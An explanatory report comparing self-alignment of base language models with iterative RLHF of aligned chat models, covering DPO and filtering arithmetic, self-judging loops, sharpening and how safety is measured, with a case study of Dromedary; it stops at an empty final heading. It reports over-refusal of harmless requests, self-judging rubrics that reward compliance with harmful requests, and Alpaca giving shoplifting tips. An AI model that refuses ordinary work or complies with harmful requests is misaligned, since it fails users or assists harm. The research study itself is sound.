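# Self-alignment from a base language model compared with iterative training of an already aligned model

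## Base models, aligned models and what "from scratch" means

Self-alignment means training a language model on data that the model itself generates and usually also judges. Its appeal is that it could require far fewer human annotations. Developers of chat assistants have long relied on people to write example answers and rank outputs. *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of such annotations in the millions for Llama 3 Instruct, a chat model from Meta.

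Alignment training can start from a base model or from an aligned model. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. An aligned model, or chat model, is one that people have already trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Researchers often describe starting from a base model as alignment "from scratch", a phrase that covers several different arrangements. A model trained this way could be as useful as one trained from an aligned model without being as safe, and much of the published work measures usefulness.

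### From text prediction to a chat model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the tokens so far, and repeating this step produces a passage. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) until its predictions fit trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code.

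In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Lambert calls a base model "a glorified autocomplete model" and compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to list the governor of Florida in the same year and John McCain, a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training as an assistant, gave the name in a full sentence, added the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. Both models gave the correct name, but the base model continued the prompt as if it were the start of a document, and a list of office-holders is a plausible document. A base model given a dangerous question might answer it, or might write three more questions of the same sort, like those on a forum page. Neither response would be much evidence of how the model handles harm.

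Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue training the model to predict the answer tokens. The model learns the question-and-answer format and whatever behavior the answers show.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a signal about which of two answers is better. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) sets out the sequence: SFT on human demonstrations, then human comparisons between outputs, then a reward model fitted to those comparisons, then reinforcement learning against the reward model. The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a number *r*(*x*, *y*). Training fits the numbers so that the preferred answer *y_w* beats the rejected answer *y_l* with probability

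$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a value between 0 and 1. The language model, written π, then generates answers, and training pushes it towards

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \; - \; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as π moves away from a reference model, π_ref, which is normally the model after SFT. β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model can drift towards answers that score well with the reward model but are actually worse.

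Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains on the pairs themselves, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

which falls as the preferred answer gains probability, relative to the reference model, over the rejected one. A cruder method is to sample many answers, keep the best and run SFT on those. In DPO and RLHF the starting model therefore matters twice, because it supplies both the initial weights and, as a rule, the reference.

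All this post-training is small compared with pretraining. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT's took under 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, and suggested that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Self-alignment extends that suggestion to the training data. If a base model already has the abilities, perhaps it can also write the data that unlocks them.

### The two loops

This report takes its distinction between base and aligned models as starting points from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024). Their system, I-SHEEP, aligns a base model over repeated rounds. Reviewing earlier work on repeated preference training, they wrote that these "iterative RLHF methods start with the aligned model", whereas they were interested in the continuous self-alignment of a base model from scratch.

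| | Base-model loop (I-SHEEP) | Iterative RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What enters | A base model and a small set of seed tasks | A model that already follows instructions, a supply of prompts, a source of preferences |
| Who generates | The latest model writes new prompts and the answers to them | The latest model writes several answers to each prompt |
| Who judges | The latest model scores its own answers | A reward model built from human comparisons, or the latest model itself |
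| Which weights change | The original base weights, trained afresh each round | Usually the weights from the round before, with a penalty for leaving a reference model |
| What comes out | A chat model and a synthetic dataset | A revised chat model |

Liang and colleagues drew this contrast in their literature review and did not test it. They compared I-SHEEP with the base model and with two systems that generate their data once, but not with any iterative RLHF system. The two approaches also differ in training method as well as starting point. I-SHEEP runs SFT on answers that pass a filter, while the iterative RLHF methods learn from preferences between answers, so a gap in scores would not by itself show that the starting point caused it. Liang and colleagues concede something close to this when they leave open how much improvement would remain after a later RLHF phase.

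Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) had earlier used "from scratch" in a different sense in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. They meant that their alignment was "independent from the existence of well-aligned LLMs like ChatGPT or GPT-4". They built an assistant named Dromedary by having a base model answer prompts under written rules and then training it on the answers. They contrasted this with Alpaca and Vicuna, chatbots that other groups had made by training LLaMA models on the outputs of OpenAI's aligned models. Alpaca also started from base weights, but it was not aligned from scratch in their sense because its 52,000 training examples came from Text-Davinci-003, which OpenAI had aligned using human supervision. In the strict sense, "from scratch" means starting from base weights and using no output from an aligned model during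 training.

### What help the phrase still allows

Even the strict sense of "from scratch" allows a good deal of human input, some of which contributes more to alignment than the rest. Seed prompts contribute the least, because they steer the topics but specify little about how an assistant should behave. Dromedary used 195 of them, most taken from Self-Instruct, a method in which a model expands a small pool of hand-written tasks into a large one.

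Dromedary had sixteen written principles, and the first told the assistant to discourage users from illegal, immoral or harmful topics, so whatever harmlessness the model acquired came at least partly from a human-written instruction. *SIGMA* (Gatys and Cheng, 2026) relies almost entirely on such text. It gives a model some high-level prompts and a "Model Spec", a document that describes the desired behaviour. The model then invents dilemmas, trains on them and acts as its own judge. Gatys and Cheng report that a spec balancing harmlessness against helpfulness was crucial to the result.

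Two papers with "minimal" in their titles used very different numbers of worked examples to align a base model. The Dromedary method used five, each with a passage of "internal thoughts" showing which rules applied. ALMA, a method from Yasunaga and colleagues, started with 5,000 prompts and answers. It also used 4,000 human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, to train the model as a judge.

Labels that mark prompts as harmful or harmless are a different kind of help. In its *AlphaAlign-Zero* experiment, *AlphaAlign* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a base model, Qwen2.5-3B, with no safety examples to imitate and only a simple safety reward that a program can verify. That reward has to distinguish prompts that call for refusal from prompts that do not, so a person or another model must have labeled the prompts first.

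The strict sense of "from scratch" rules out only text from an aligned model, but such text can still enter training indirectly. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024), the model wrote and scored its own answers, but in the main experiments a fixed chat model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts. Anthropic's Claude 2, also an aligned model, contributed no training text but compared successive checkpoints to decide when DPO training should stop.

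The judge's instructions, a paragraph of prose written by people, are also easy to overlook and aren't usually counted as annotation. Yuan and colleagues tried two prompts with the same fine-tuned judge. It agreed with human rankings on 26.6% of answer pairs with one prompt and 65.1% with the other.

*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) reviews earlier methods and similarly finds that the supervision models generate for themselves typically relies on a supplied policy, a set of principles or a separate safety-trained model. Base models may also have already learned some chatbot behaviour, since their pretraining text can contain chatbot conversations.

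### Where Self-Rewarding belongs

Researchers disagree about how to classify at least one well-known system. Liang and colleagues list *Self-Rewarding Language Models* among the methods that start with an aligned model. In the ALMA paper, Yasunaga and colleagues call it the work closest to their own and say that it "primarily uses a base model for self-alignment". Jason Weston is an author of both the ALMA and Self-Rewarding papers, so the second description comes partly from someone who worked on the system.

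Both descriptions can be defended because the weights come from a base model, but the first model to generate its own training data had already been taught by people to follow instructions. M0 is the plain Llama 2 70B base model. SFT on human seed data, including 3,200 conversations from the volunteer-written Open Assistant collection, turns M0 into M1. M1 then answers prompts and scores the answers, and DPO on the resulting pairs produces M2. M2 repeats the process to produce M3.

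The second question is awkward for ALMA too, because ALMA also runs SFT on human seed data before its own models generate any answers. Each later round of ALMA starts again from the original base weights, whereas Self-Rewarding continues from the previous round's weights.

"Aligned" usually means that a model follows instructions or that it has been trained for safety, and M1 is aligned only in the first sense. Yuan and colleagues gave it no dedicated safety training and name such training as future work. If they had started from Llama 2-Chat, they would have had a model that Meta had already trained for safety. Results from Self-Rewarding, whichever list they appear on, are therefore weak evidence about what a safety-trained starting point contributes.

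### Helpfulness, harmlessness and how to measure them

Helpfulness is the degree to which an answer does what the user asked, accurately and clearly. Harmlessness is the degree to which a model avoids answers that would assist or cause harm. The two don't conflict on most prompts, but they do when the request itself is harmful, because an answer that fully complies would then assist or cause harm.

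The most common safety measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer. If 30 of 200 such prompts succeed, the rate is 15%. The rate depends on how hard the attackers tried and who decides what counts as harmful, so results from different test sets are hard to compare. A model can also reach zero by refusing everything. Careful studies therefore also report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Lambert gives the example of a model that will not explain how to kill a Linux process. The *AlphaAlign-Zero* experiment tracked both rates during training. Even a low attack success rate needs further checking in a base model, because the model may have gone off topic without refusing anything.

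AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use a GPT model to grade answers, while IFEval checks whether an answer followed its instructions. None of MT-Bench's eight question categories, which include coding and roleplay, covers safety.

How far the two qualities can diverge shows in a test that Sun and colleagues ran, in which a model picks the better of two ready-made answers. On the helpful items their reproduction of Alpaca and OpenAI's ChatGPT both scored 0.85. On the harmless items Alpaca scored 0.76 and ChatGPT 0.95. Someone who saw only the first pair of numbers would call the models equals. (The test shows which answer a model rates as more likely, which is some way from what it would write under attack.)

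InstructGPT is a second case. Human raters clearly preferred it to GPT-3, and it produced somewhat less toxic text, but OpenAI found no significant improvement in how often it produced sexual or violent content or denigrated a protected group. OpenAI also warned that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to misuse, because it will follow unsafe instructions too.

A self-judging loop can build this gap into its own data. The I-SHEEP judge scores answers for quality and for adherence to the instruction, and gives the lowest score, 1, to an answer that "does not comply with the instruction". On a literal reading, a polite refusal of a bomb-making request would score 1 and be filtered out. The Self-Rewarding judge awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none for declining. Liang and colleagues tested I-SHEEP on chat and standard capability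 benchmarks but not for safety. Yasunaga and colleagues focused on helpfulness and accuracy and left a deeper study of safety to others, and Yuan and colleagues list safety evaluation as work they had not yet done.

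## What the starting point changes in theory

The starting model determines how often good answers appear before self-alignment begins and, because the same model usually acts as the judge, how well the process can separate good answers from bad ones. For a given judge, the mathematics of preference training describes the effect of the starting frequency exactly.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

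RLHF and DPO both maximise the expected reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build their method on the exact solution to that problem. For each prompt *x*, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can see why by rewriting the objective in terms of π*:

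$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term β log *Z*(*x*) doesn't depend on π. The divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

Training therefore reweights the answers that the reference model already gives. If two answers earn the same reward and one starts out ten times as likely as the other, it ends up ten times as likely. Comparing two answers cancels *Z*(*x*) and leaves a rule about odds:

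$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{safe})}{\pi^*(\text{unsafe})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{safe})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{unsafe})} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{safe}} - r_{\text{unsafe}}}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose every answer to a dangerous prompt is either safe or unsafe, and safe answers earn a reward 3β higher than unsafe ones. Training then multiplies the odds of a safe answer by *e*³, or about 20. A base model that answers safely 10% of the time starts with odds of 1 to 9 and ends at about 2.2 to 1, which is 69%. A chat model that answers safely 90% of the time starts at 9 to 1 and ends near 181 to 1, which is 99.5%. With the same reward and penalty, the base model still answers unsafely almost a third of the time, compared with about one time in 180 for the chat model.

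The base model, which starts at 10%, would also reach 99.5% with a reward gap of about 7.4β, or with the original gap and a β about 40% as large. Repeated rounds would work too, because the exponents add when each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. The base model would reach about 98% after two rounds and 99.9% after three.

Alignment from a base model is less protected against errors in the reward than further training of an already aligned model. It requires a bigger shift from the reference model, so it depends more on the reward staying accurate for answers that the reference model rarely gives.

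The example assumes that there are only two kinds of answer, that rewards are equal within each kind, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that the reward tracks safety. It also gives both models the same reward gap, whereas in self-alignment each model would supply its own rewards. Finally, it uses the raw base model as the reference instead of the usual model after SFT. When Rafailov and colleagues have no SFT model, they make a substitute by training on the preferred answers. In practice, then, this earlier training would usually have changed the base model's 10% before the penalty applied. I-SHEEP, which uses only SFT, has no such penalty.

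### What repeated filtering does

Filtering follows similar arithmetic. Suppose that 30% of a model's samples are good, and that the judge keeps 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Out of 100 samples, 24 good and 28 bad ones survive, so 46% of the training data is good. If the model learns to reproduce that data, the next round of filtering raises the good share from 46% to 63%. Each round doubles the odds that a sample is good, because the judge is twice as likely to keep a good sample as a bad one.

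| Good share of samples | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low start, useful judge | 30% | 46% | 63% |
| High start, same judge | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Low start, reversed judge | 30% | 18% | 10% |

The reversed judge keeps 40% of the good samples and 80% of the bad ones. The I-SHEEP rubric, read literally, would act like this judge on harmful requests because it marks down refusals. On harmless requests it would mostly sort answers correctly, so one loop could make a model both more helpful and less safe.

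The table is based on the assumptions that the model reproduces the filtered data exactly and that the judge stays equally good. A system would then match the same data whether it restarted from the base weights each round or continued from the latest ones. The two approaches could give different results in practice because training only approximates the data.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats filtering and penalised reinforcement learning as versions of one procedure. In both, the target is the old model's distribution multiplied by a weight that depends on the judge's score. The weight is exp(score/β) in reinforcement learning, while in filtering it is one above a threshold and zero below. The useful judge in the table has the same effect as a reward gap of about 0.7β.

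### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can only improve itself this way if its judgement adds something to its first attempts. Song and colleagues measure this with the generation-verification gap,

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

Here *f* is the model that generates answers, *g* is the model that scores them, and *J* is the true average quality. The expression in square brackets represents *f*'s answers reweighted by *g*'s scores. In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model. The first round in the filtering example has a gap of 16 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement. On a single prompt, a gain of 16 points out of a possible 70 would be a relative gap of 23%.

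Progress requires samples that vary in quality, scores that carry information about quality, and an update that closely reproduces the reweighted answers. The total gain is at least the gap minus whatever the update loses.

The main experiments used only base models, to exclude the effects of post-training. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and scored each one once. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the smallest Qwen-1.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) answered 11% correctly, and six of the eight ways of selecting answers by its own scores slightly lowered accuracy. The 72-billion-parameter version answered 75% correctly, and all eight ways raised accuracy, by 2 to 6 points. With some scoring methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

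The task mattered as much as the size of the model. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model, probably because checking an answer requires the same factual knowledge as giving it. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained much, even though a sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. Selection raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%.

Song and colleagues didn't test safety, so we have to guess where it falls between these cases. Spotting working weapon instructions in a finished answer seems similar to checking a sudoku. Knowing that a request calls for a refusal is more like trivia, because a model that hasn't learned the norm won't follow it when answering or apply it when judging. We would need experiments to find out how much of this norm base models have learned.

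Part of a base model's early progress may also come from learning how to format answers rather than from better judgement. After one round of training, the 7B and 14B Qwen-1.5 models improved by more than selection could explain. Song and colleagues traced the excess to the models learning to present answers in the format the benchmark required. A chat model would already have much of that skill, so comparing first-round gains could make the base model look better than it is.

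### Sharpening

Self-training can't create information that the model doesn't already have. To explain how it could still improve a model, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model has knowledge which ordinary sampling rarely brings out. Scoring one answer takes little compute, but finding the highest-scoring answer among all possible texts can be intractable. Training on high-scoring samples does some of that search in advance. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening, because it concentrates probability on the answers that the model itself scores highest.

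For their theorems they use a very simple score, the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives to an answer. Putting this score into the penalised objective gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

Likely answers become more likely, and unlikely answers become rarer still. The difficulty of doing this depends on the coverage coefficient,

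$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where *y*\*(*x*) is the most probable answer to the prompt. If that answer has a 1% chance on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. If it has a 0.01% chance, the coefficient is 10,000.

Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling answers and reading their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. SFT on the best of many samples comes close to that minimum. A form of reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage, but the proof requires a model class with suitable structure and a clear margin between the most probable answer and the rest.

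This score poses a problem for alignment because the most probable answer may not be the safe one. If a prompt has only two possible answers and β is 1, a safe answer that starts at 90% rises to 98.8%, while one that starts at 10% falls to 1.2%. With an external reward, the starting point changed only how far training had to go, but when the reward is the model's own probabilities, the starting point can also determine whether training makes the safe answer more or less likely.

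Real prompts have many possible answers, and sharpening favours the single most probable text, which may not belong to the most common type of answer. For example, a stock refusal could be the most probable text even when most samples comply, because it is short. Huang and colleagues found that selecting by probability sometimes favoured short responses. This could help safety, but it could also make the model refuse harmless requests.

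The experimental support for sharpening comes mostly from models that already follow instructions. Nearly all the models Huang and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned, although they use "base" for whatever model the process starts from, including one that has been through SFT or RLHF. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the most probable of 50 sampled answers to each question. Accuracy improved by about 19% on the MATH benchmark and by under 2% on GSM8K, relative to the original model taking its most likely token at each step. In some cases where the starting model performed poorly, its probabilities were a bad guide to quality, and drawing more samples made the selected answers worse. None of the tasks measured harmlessness.

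### Varied samples and shared blind spots

A base model's advantage is probably variety. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained on maths by reinforcement learning. Across 16 answers to a competition problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average and the trained version 3.2. The trained version isn't a chat model, so this is only indirect evidence about how safety training affects variety. Some of a base model's variety also comes from answers that wander off the question, which help only if the judge can recognise them.

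A base model is probably worse at judging answers, because it has had no training in following a marking scheme. On sudoku, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles as a base model and 8.2% after instruction tuning, so the two versions were about equally good at generating solutions. Selecting answers by the model's own verdicts added 17 points for the base model and 23 for the tuned one. This comparison covers only one pair of models on 288 puzzles, and at 7B the gains were negligible for both versions. Song and colleagues also found that tuned models gave noisier results overall, and that their relative gap didn't always grow with model size.

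Pairing a better judge with a better generator doesn't guarantee a bigger gain. When Song and colleagues mixed models of different sizes, stronger judges widened the gap and stronger generators narrowed it, because a strong generator's mistakes are harder to detect. An aligned model may have few safety failures left, and those may be the ones it fails to detect when judging its own outputs.

An aligned model passes on both its skills and its blind spots, because the answers that reflect them are already common. For example, a chat model might usually refuse dangerous requests but respond safely only 1% of the time when a request is disguised in an unusual way. If the judge recognizes the danger and gives safe answers a reward 3β higher than unsafe ones, one round raises the share of safe answers to 17%. If the judge is the same model and also misses the danger, it may score safe and unsafe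 answers equally, in which case the share stays at 1% no matter how many rounds follow. Over-refusal also persists if the judge rates an unnecessary refusal as highly as a helpful answer.

A base model also has blind spots, and a self-judging loop can strengthen them. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 7B over several rounds with different judges and measured the range of problems it could solve. The range didn't shrink when answers were checked against the true ones, but it did when a stronger but imperfect model judged them, because on some questions the trained model settled on wrong answers that the judge had marked correct. The experiment used maths problems. Safety training usually has no answer key, so this kind of error could be harder to notice.

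### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Even if training only reweights the reference model's answers, the starting model doesn't in principle limit what the final model can do. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model normally gives every finite text some positive probability, so training could amplify any answer. But many answers are so improbable that no realistic amount of sampling would find them, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning reaches them in practice.

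The dispute mostly concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks an answer against a known solution or a set of tests. Yue, Chen and colleagues argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that current versions of this training add no fundamentally new reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32B base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

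The pattern didn't depend on starting from a raw base model. Yue and colleagues started their maths runs from base models and their coding runs from models that already had further training, and the trends were much the same. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the reference model didn't preserve the lost range. It left single-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This is a little surprising, because Rafailov and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to maintain diversity.

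In contrast, a model trained on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues show. Strict alignment from scratch doesn't allow similar help from an aligned model's outputs.

One objection is that a base model might reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, especially with hundreds of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a success only when both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On this measure, a trained Qwen model beat its 32B base model at every number of attempts tested, up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked some of the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved,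 and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses don't explain those cases, but 25 problems from an easy benchmark are too few to show whether the same is true of harder ones.

Wu and colleagues tracked individual problems instead of averages, and found that reinforcement learning added some problems to those a model could solve but removed more. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model from an unusually long reinforcement learning run, solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that its starting model had solved at least once. Both models solved another 2,388. The starting model had itself learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so it was not a raw base model.

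These counts, and therefore what "new" means in this debate, depend on how many samples the researchers draw. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts and about an 81% chance in 16,384.

A more optimistic reply is that the limit comes from the choice of training problems. If none of a model's samples for a problem is correct, standard reinforcement learning gets no signal from it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can overcome this and extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. For self-alignment, the equivalent would be to start with easier prompts to which a base model sometimes responds safely, then move to harder ones.

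Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers except where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's token at those positions recovered 90.5% of the gain, while using the base model's own most likely token recovered about half. Sharpening the base model's distribution without any training also failed to match the trained model. It added a few points on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on the competition ones. The base model could evidently write most of a good solution but needed outside help with a small share of the tokens.

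If alignment works similarly, much of the difference between a base model and a chat model might come from a few early tokens that begin a refusal. A refusal is also far easier to produce than a competition proof, so the limits on what a base model can produce may matter less for simple refusals than for maths. They could matter more for requests that call for a careful partial answer.

We should also read these results the opposite way for safety. One correct answer in 256 attempts at a maths problem is a sign of hidden ability, but a harmful answer that rare is a weakness that a persistent attacker can find. The chat model in the first example ended up 99.5% safe, yet across 100 independent attempts it would have about a 42% chance of giving at least one unsafe answer. The loss of range that Yue and colleagues treat as a drawback of reinforcement learning would be welcome if the lost answers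 were harmful. But the penalised objective makes harmful answers rarer without ever removing them, whichever model training starts from.

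## Self-alignment of a base model in a single pass

The simplest way to self-align a base model is in a single pass. The model answers a large set of prompts under some human guidance and is then trained on the results, without repeating the process. Developers built three assistants this way in 2023: Dromedary, its successor Dromedary-2, and ALMoST. Their reports on the finished systems show what a single pass can produce, but give much less evidence about which part of the method mattered, because the developers usually changed several things at once. The scores are also dated, since they come from Meta's first two generations of LLaMA models and chatbots of the same period.

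### Dromedary's four stages

Dromedary and ALMoST both rely on a prompt generator from *Self-Instruct* (2022). In that method, a base model generates new tasks and answers, a filter removes poor or repetitive ones, and the rest join a hand-written pool used to prompt the model for the next batch. The same model then trains on the collection to follow instructions better.

Sun and colleagues extended this into a four-stage method called SELF-ALIGN and applied it to LLaMA-65B, a base model. They later tested the finished assistant with questions that included how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Following a similar question through training shows what each stage contributes.

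LLaMA generated 267,597 prompts from the 175 Self-Instruct seeds and another 99,121 from 20 extra seeds, each pairing a topic with a type of question. Sun and colleagues call the second set "red-teaming", by which they mean questions that a model can't answer or is likely to get wrong, such as who will win the 2028 election. The term usually means attacking a model to make it misbehave, but none of the 20 seeds asks for anything harmful. The closest is a question about the right thing to do when you see someone stealing from a store. A request for shoplifting tips would enter the training set only if LLaMA happened to generate one.

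LLaMA then answered each prompt after reading about 1,800 tokens of instructions, which contained the sixteen principles and the five worked examples. It first wrote "internal thoughts" like those in the examples. For the shoplifting question, it would presumably write that theft is illegal and cite the rule on harmful topics and the rule on checking whether a question is ethical. It would have to infer this from the rules alone, because the five examples deal with a future president, an obscure person, a sorting program, the weather and the alpaca's family, and none shows a refusal on grounds of harm.

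Sun and colleagues discarded low-quality answers, which left 258,878 pairs of prompts and answers. They removed the principles, examples and internal thoughts, then fine-tuned the base model on what remained, a step they call "principle engraving". The shoplifting question, for example, would appear with only its refusal, so the model would learn to refuse without being shown the principles. They report that the fine-tuned model did better on alignment benchmarks than the base model prompted with the full instructions. They also added 910 adapted pairs from the Vicuna project to teach the model its identity.

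**Training for longer answers.** The engraved model was often too brief, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia without answering the question. So Sun and colleagues prompted it to write at length, collected 358,777 of its answers and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. The prompt also describes an assistant that redirects users who ask harmful questions and explains the negative consequences. A refusal to help with shoplifting would probably be longer after this stage and include reasons.

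Dromedary, the finished model, gave a very similar answer. It said it could not provide the information, then listed seven reasons not to steal, including jail and harm to the store's employees. Alpaca, which had learned from an aligned model's outputs, gave tips for avoiding detection.

Dromedary's refusal of a harmful request begins "As an AI language model, I am unable to", moves on to "However, I can", and ends with a numbered list. The worked examples about the weather and the 2025 president have nearly the same structure, but there the assistant is admitting that it doesn't know something. LLaMA seems to have reused this template for ignorance to refuse a harmful request. Dromedary gave a similar answer when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, so the stock opening is weak evidence that the model had recognised a danger.

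### What the safety scores measured

The main safety evidence comes from the harmless category of HHH ("helpful, honest and harmless"), a test in which a model picks the better of two ready-made answers. LLaMA scored 0.71, Dromedary 0.91 and ChatGPT 0.95. Each category has roughly 50 questions, so Dromedary got about ten more right than LLaMA, its base model, and about two fewer than ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues gave LLaMA the same prompt as Dromedary, including the passage about redirecting harmful inquiries, so the prompt alone can't account for the improvement over LLaMA.

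The score is still weak evidence of what Dromedary would write under attack, because the test mostly measures how well the model judges answers that someone else has written. In a conversation, the model has to write the safe answer itself, perhaps after the user has disguised the request or spent several turns arguing for it. A model could recognise the better answer nine times out of ten and still comply with a harmful request when it isn't given a refusal to choose.

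The sample conversations come closer to real use, but Sun and colleagues printed only a few, and the harmful requests in them are direct. Some of the answers are hard to classify as safe or unsafe. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", Dromedary declined to give a definitive answer and then listed purported polling figures on Americans' opinions of Asians. The answer is neither a refusal nor compliance with a dangerous request, but it implies that a poll might settle a prejudiced question.

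Later work such as *AlphaAlign* has measured some of what is missing here, including attack success and over-refusal. The I-SHEEP experiments, which used Dromedary as the first round, measured neither.

Sun and colleagues also tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. It measures honesty and has little to do with whether a model helps someone cause harm.

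| Model | Truthful answers | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B (base) | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Dromedary before training for longer answers | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Final Dromedary | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A model can score as truthful by saying almost nothing, so the second column counts only answers that are also informative. On that measure, Dromedary's improvement over LLaMA falls from 15 points to 8. Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, did better than Dromedary on both measures with about a fifth of the parameters. When GPT-4 graded answers to general questions, Dromedary beat Alpaca and Text-Davinci-003 but lost to Vicuna and ChatGPT. Copying an aligned model was evidently still the easier way to make a good assistant in 2023.

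### Aligning first and following instructions later

SELF-ALIGN starts with its written principles and ends with training for fuller, more helpful answers. Sun and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual order, in which instruction-following comes first, but they leave open which order is better.

The case for aligning first is plausible. A model that has learned only to follow instructions will follow harmful ones too, as OpenAI warned about InstructGPT, and later safety training has to undo that behavior. But Dromedary is a poor test of the idea. Its last stage starts again from the base weights and trains on answers that an aligned model wrote, so the final model learns alignment and helpfulness together rather than in sequence. Sun and colleagues also didn't train a version in the usual order for comparison.

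Training for longer answers lowered the overall HHH score from 0.85 to 0.83, a drop called the "verbose tax" in the paper. Most of it came from the miscellaneous category, which fell from 0.88 to 0.81. The harmless score stayed at 0.91, so there was no measured loss of safety, though the test was small.

A more serious problem is that Dromedary sometimes broke its own principles. One principle is to admit a lack of knowledge. In one of the five worked examples, which illustrates this principle, a user asks "who is Zhiqing Sun" (the paper's first author), and the assistant says that it lacks information and asks for more context. Given the same question, the finished Dromedary described a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, born in 1966. Sun and colleagues present this as a hallucination and warn against treating their procedure as a definitive guardrail. If the model can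 break a rule on the question used to illustrate it, we shouldn't assume that it will follow a rule about harm with no worked example under pressure.

Sun and colleagues left to future work both human evaluation and experiments that add or remove individual principles. Without those experiments, we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.71 to 0.91 came from the rule on harmful topics. Some of it could have come from general practice at answering like an assistant.

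### SALMON and its adjustable reward model

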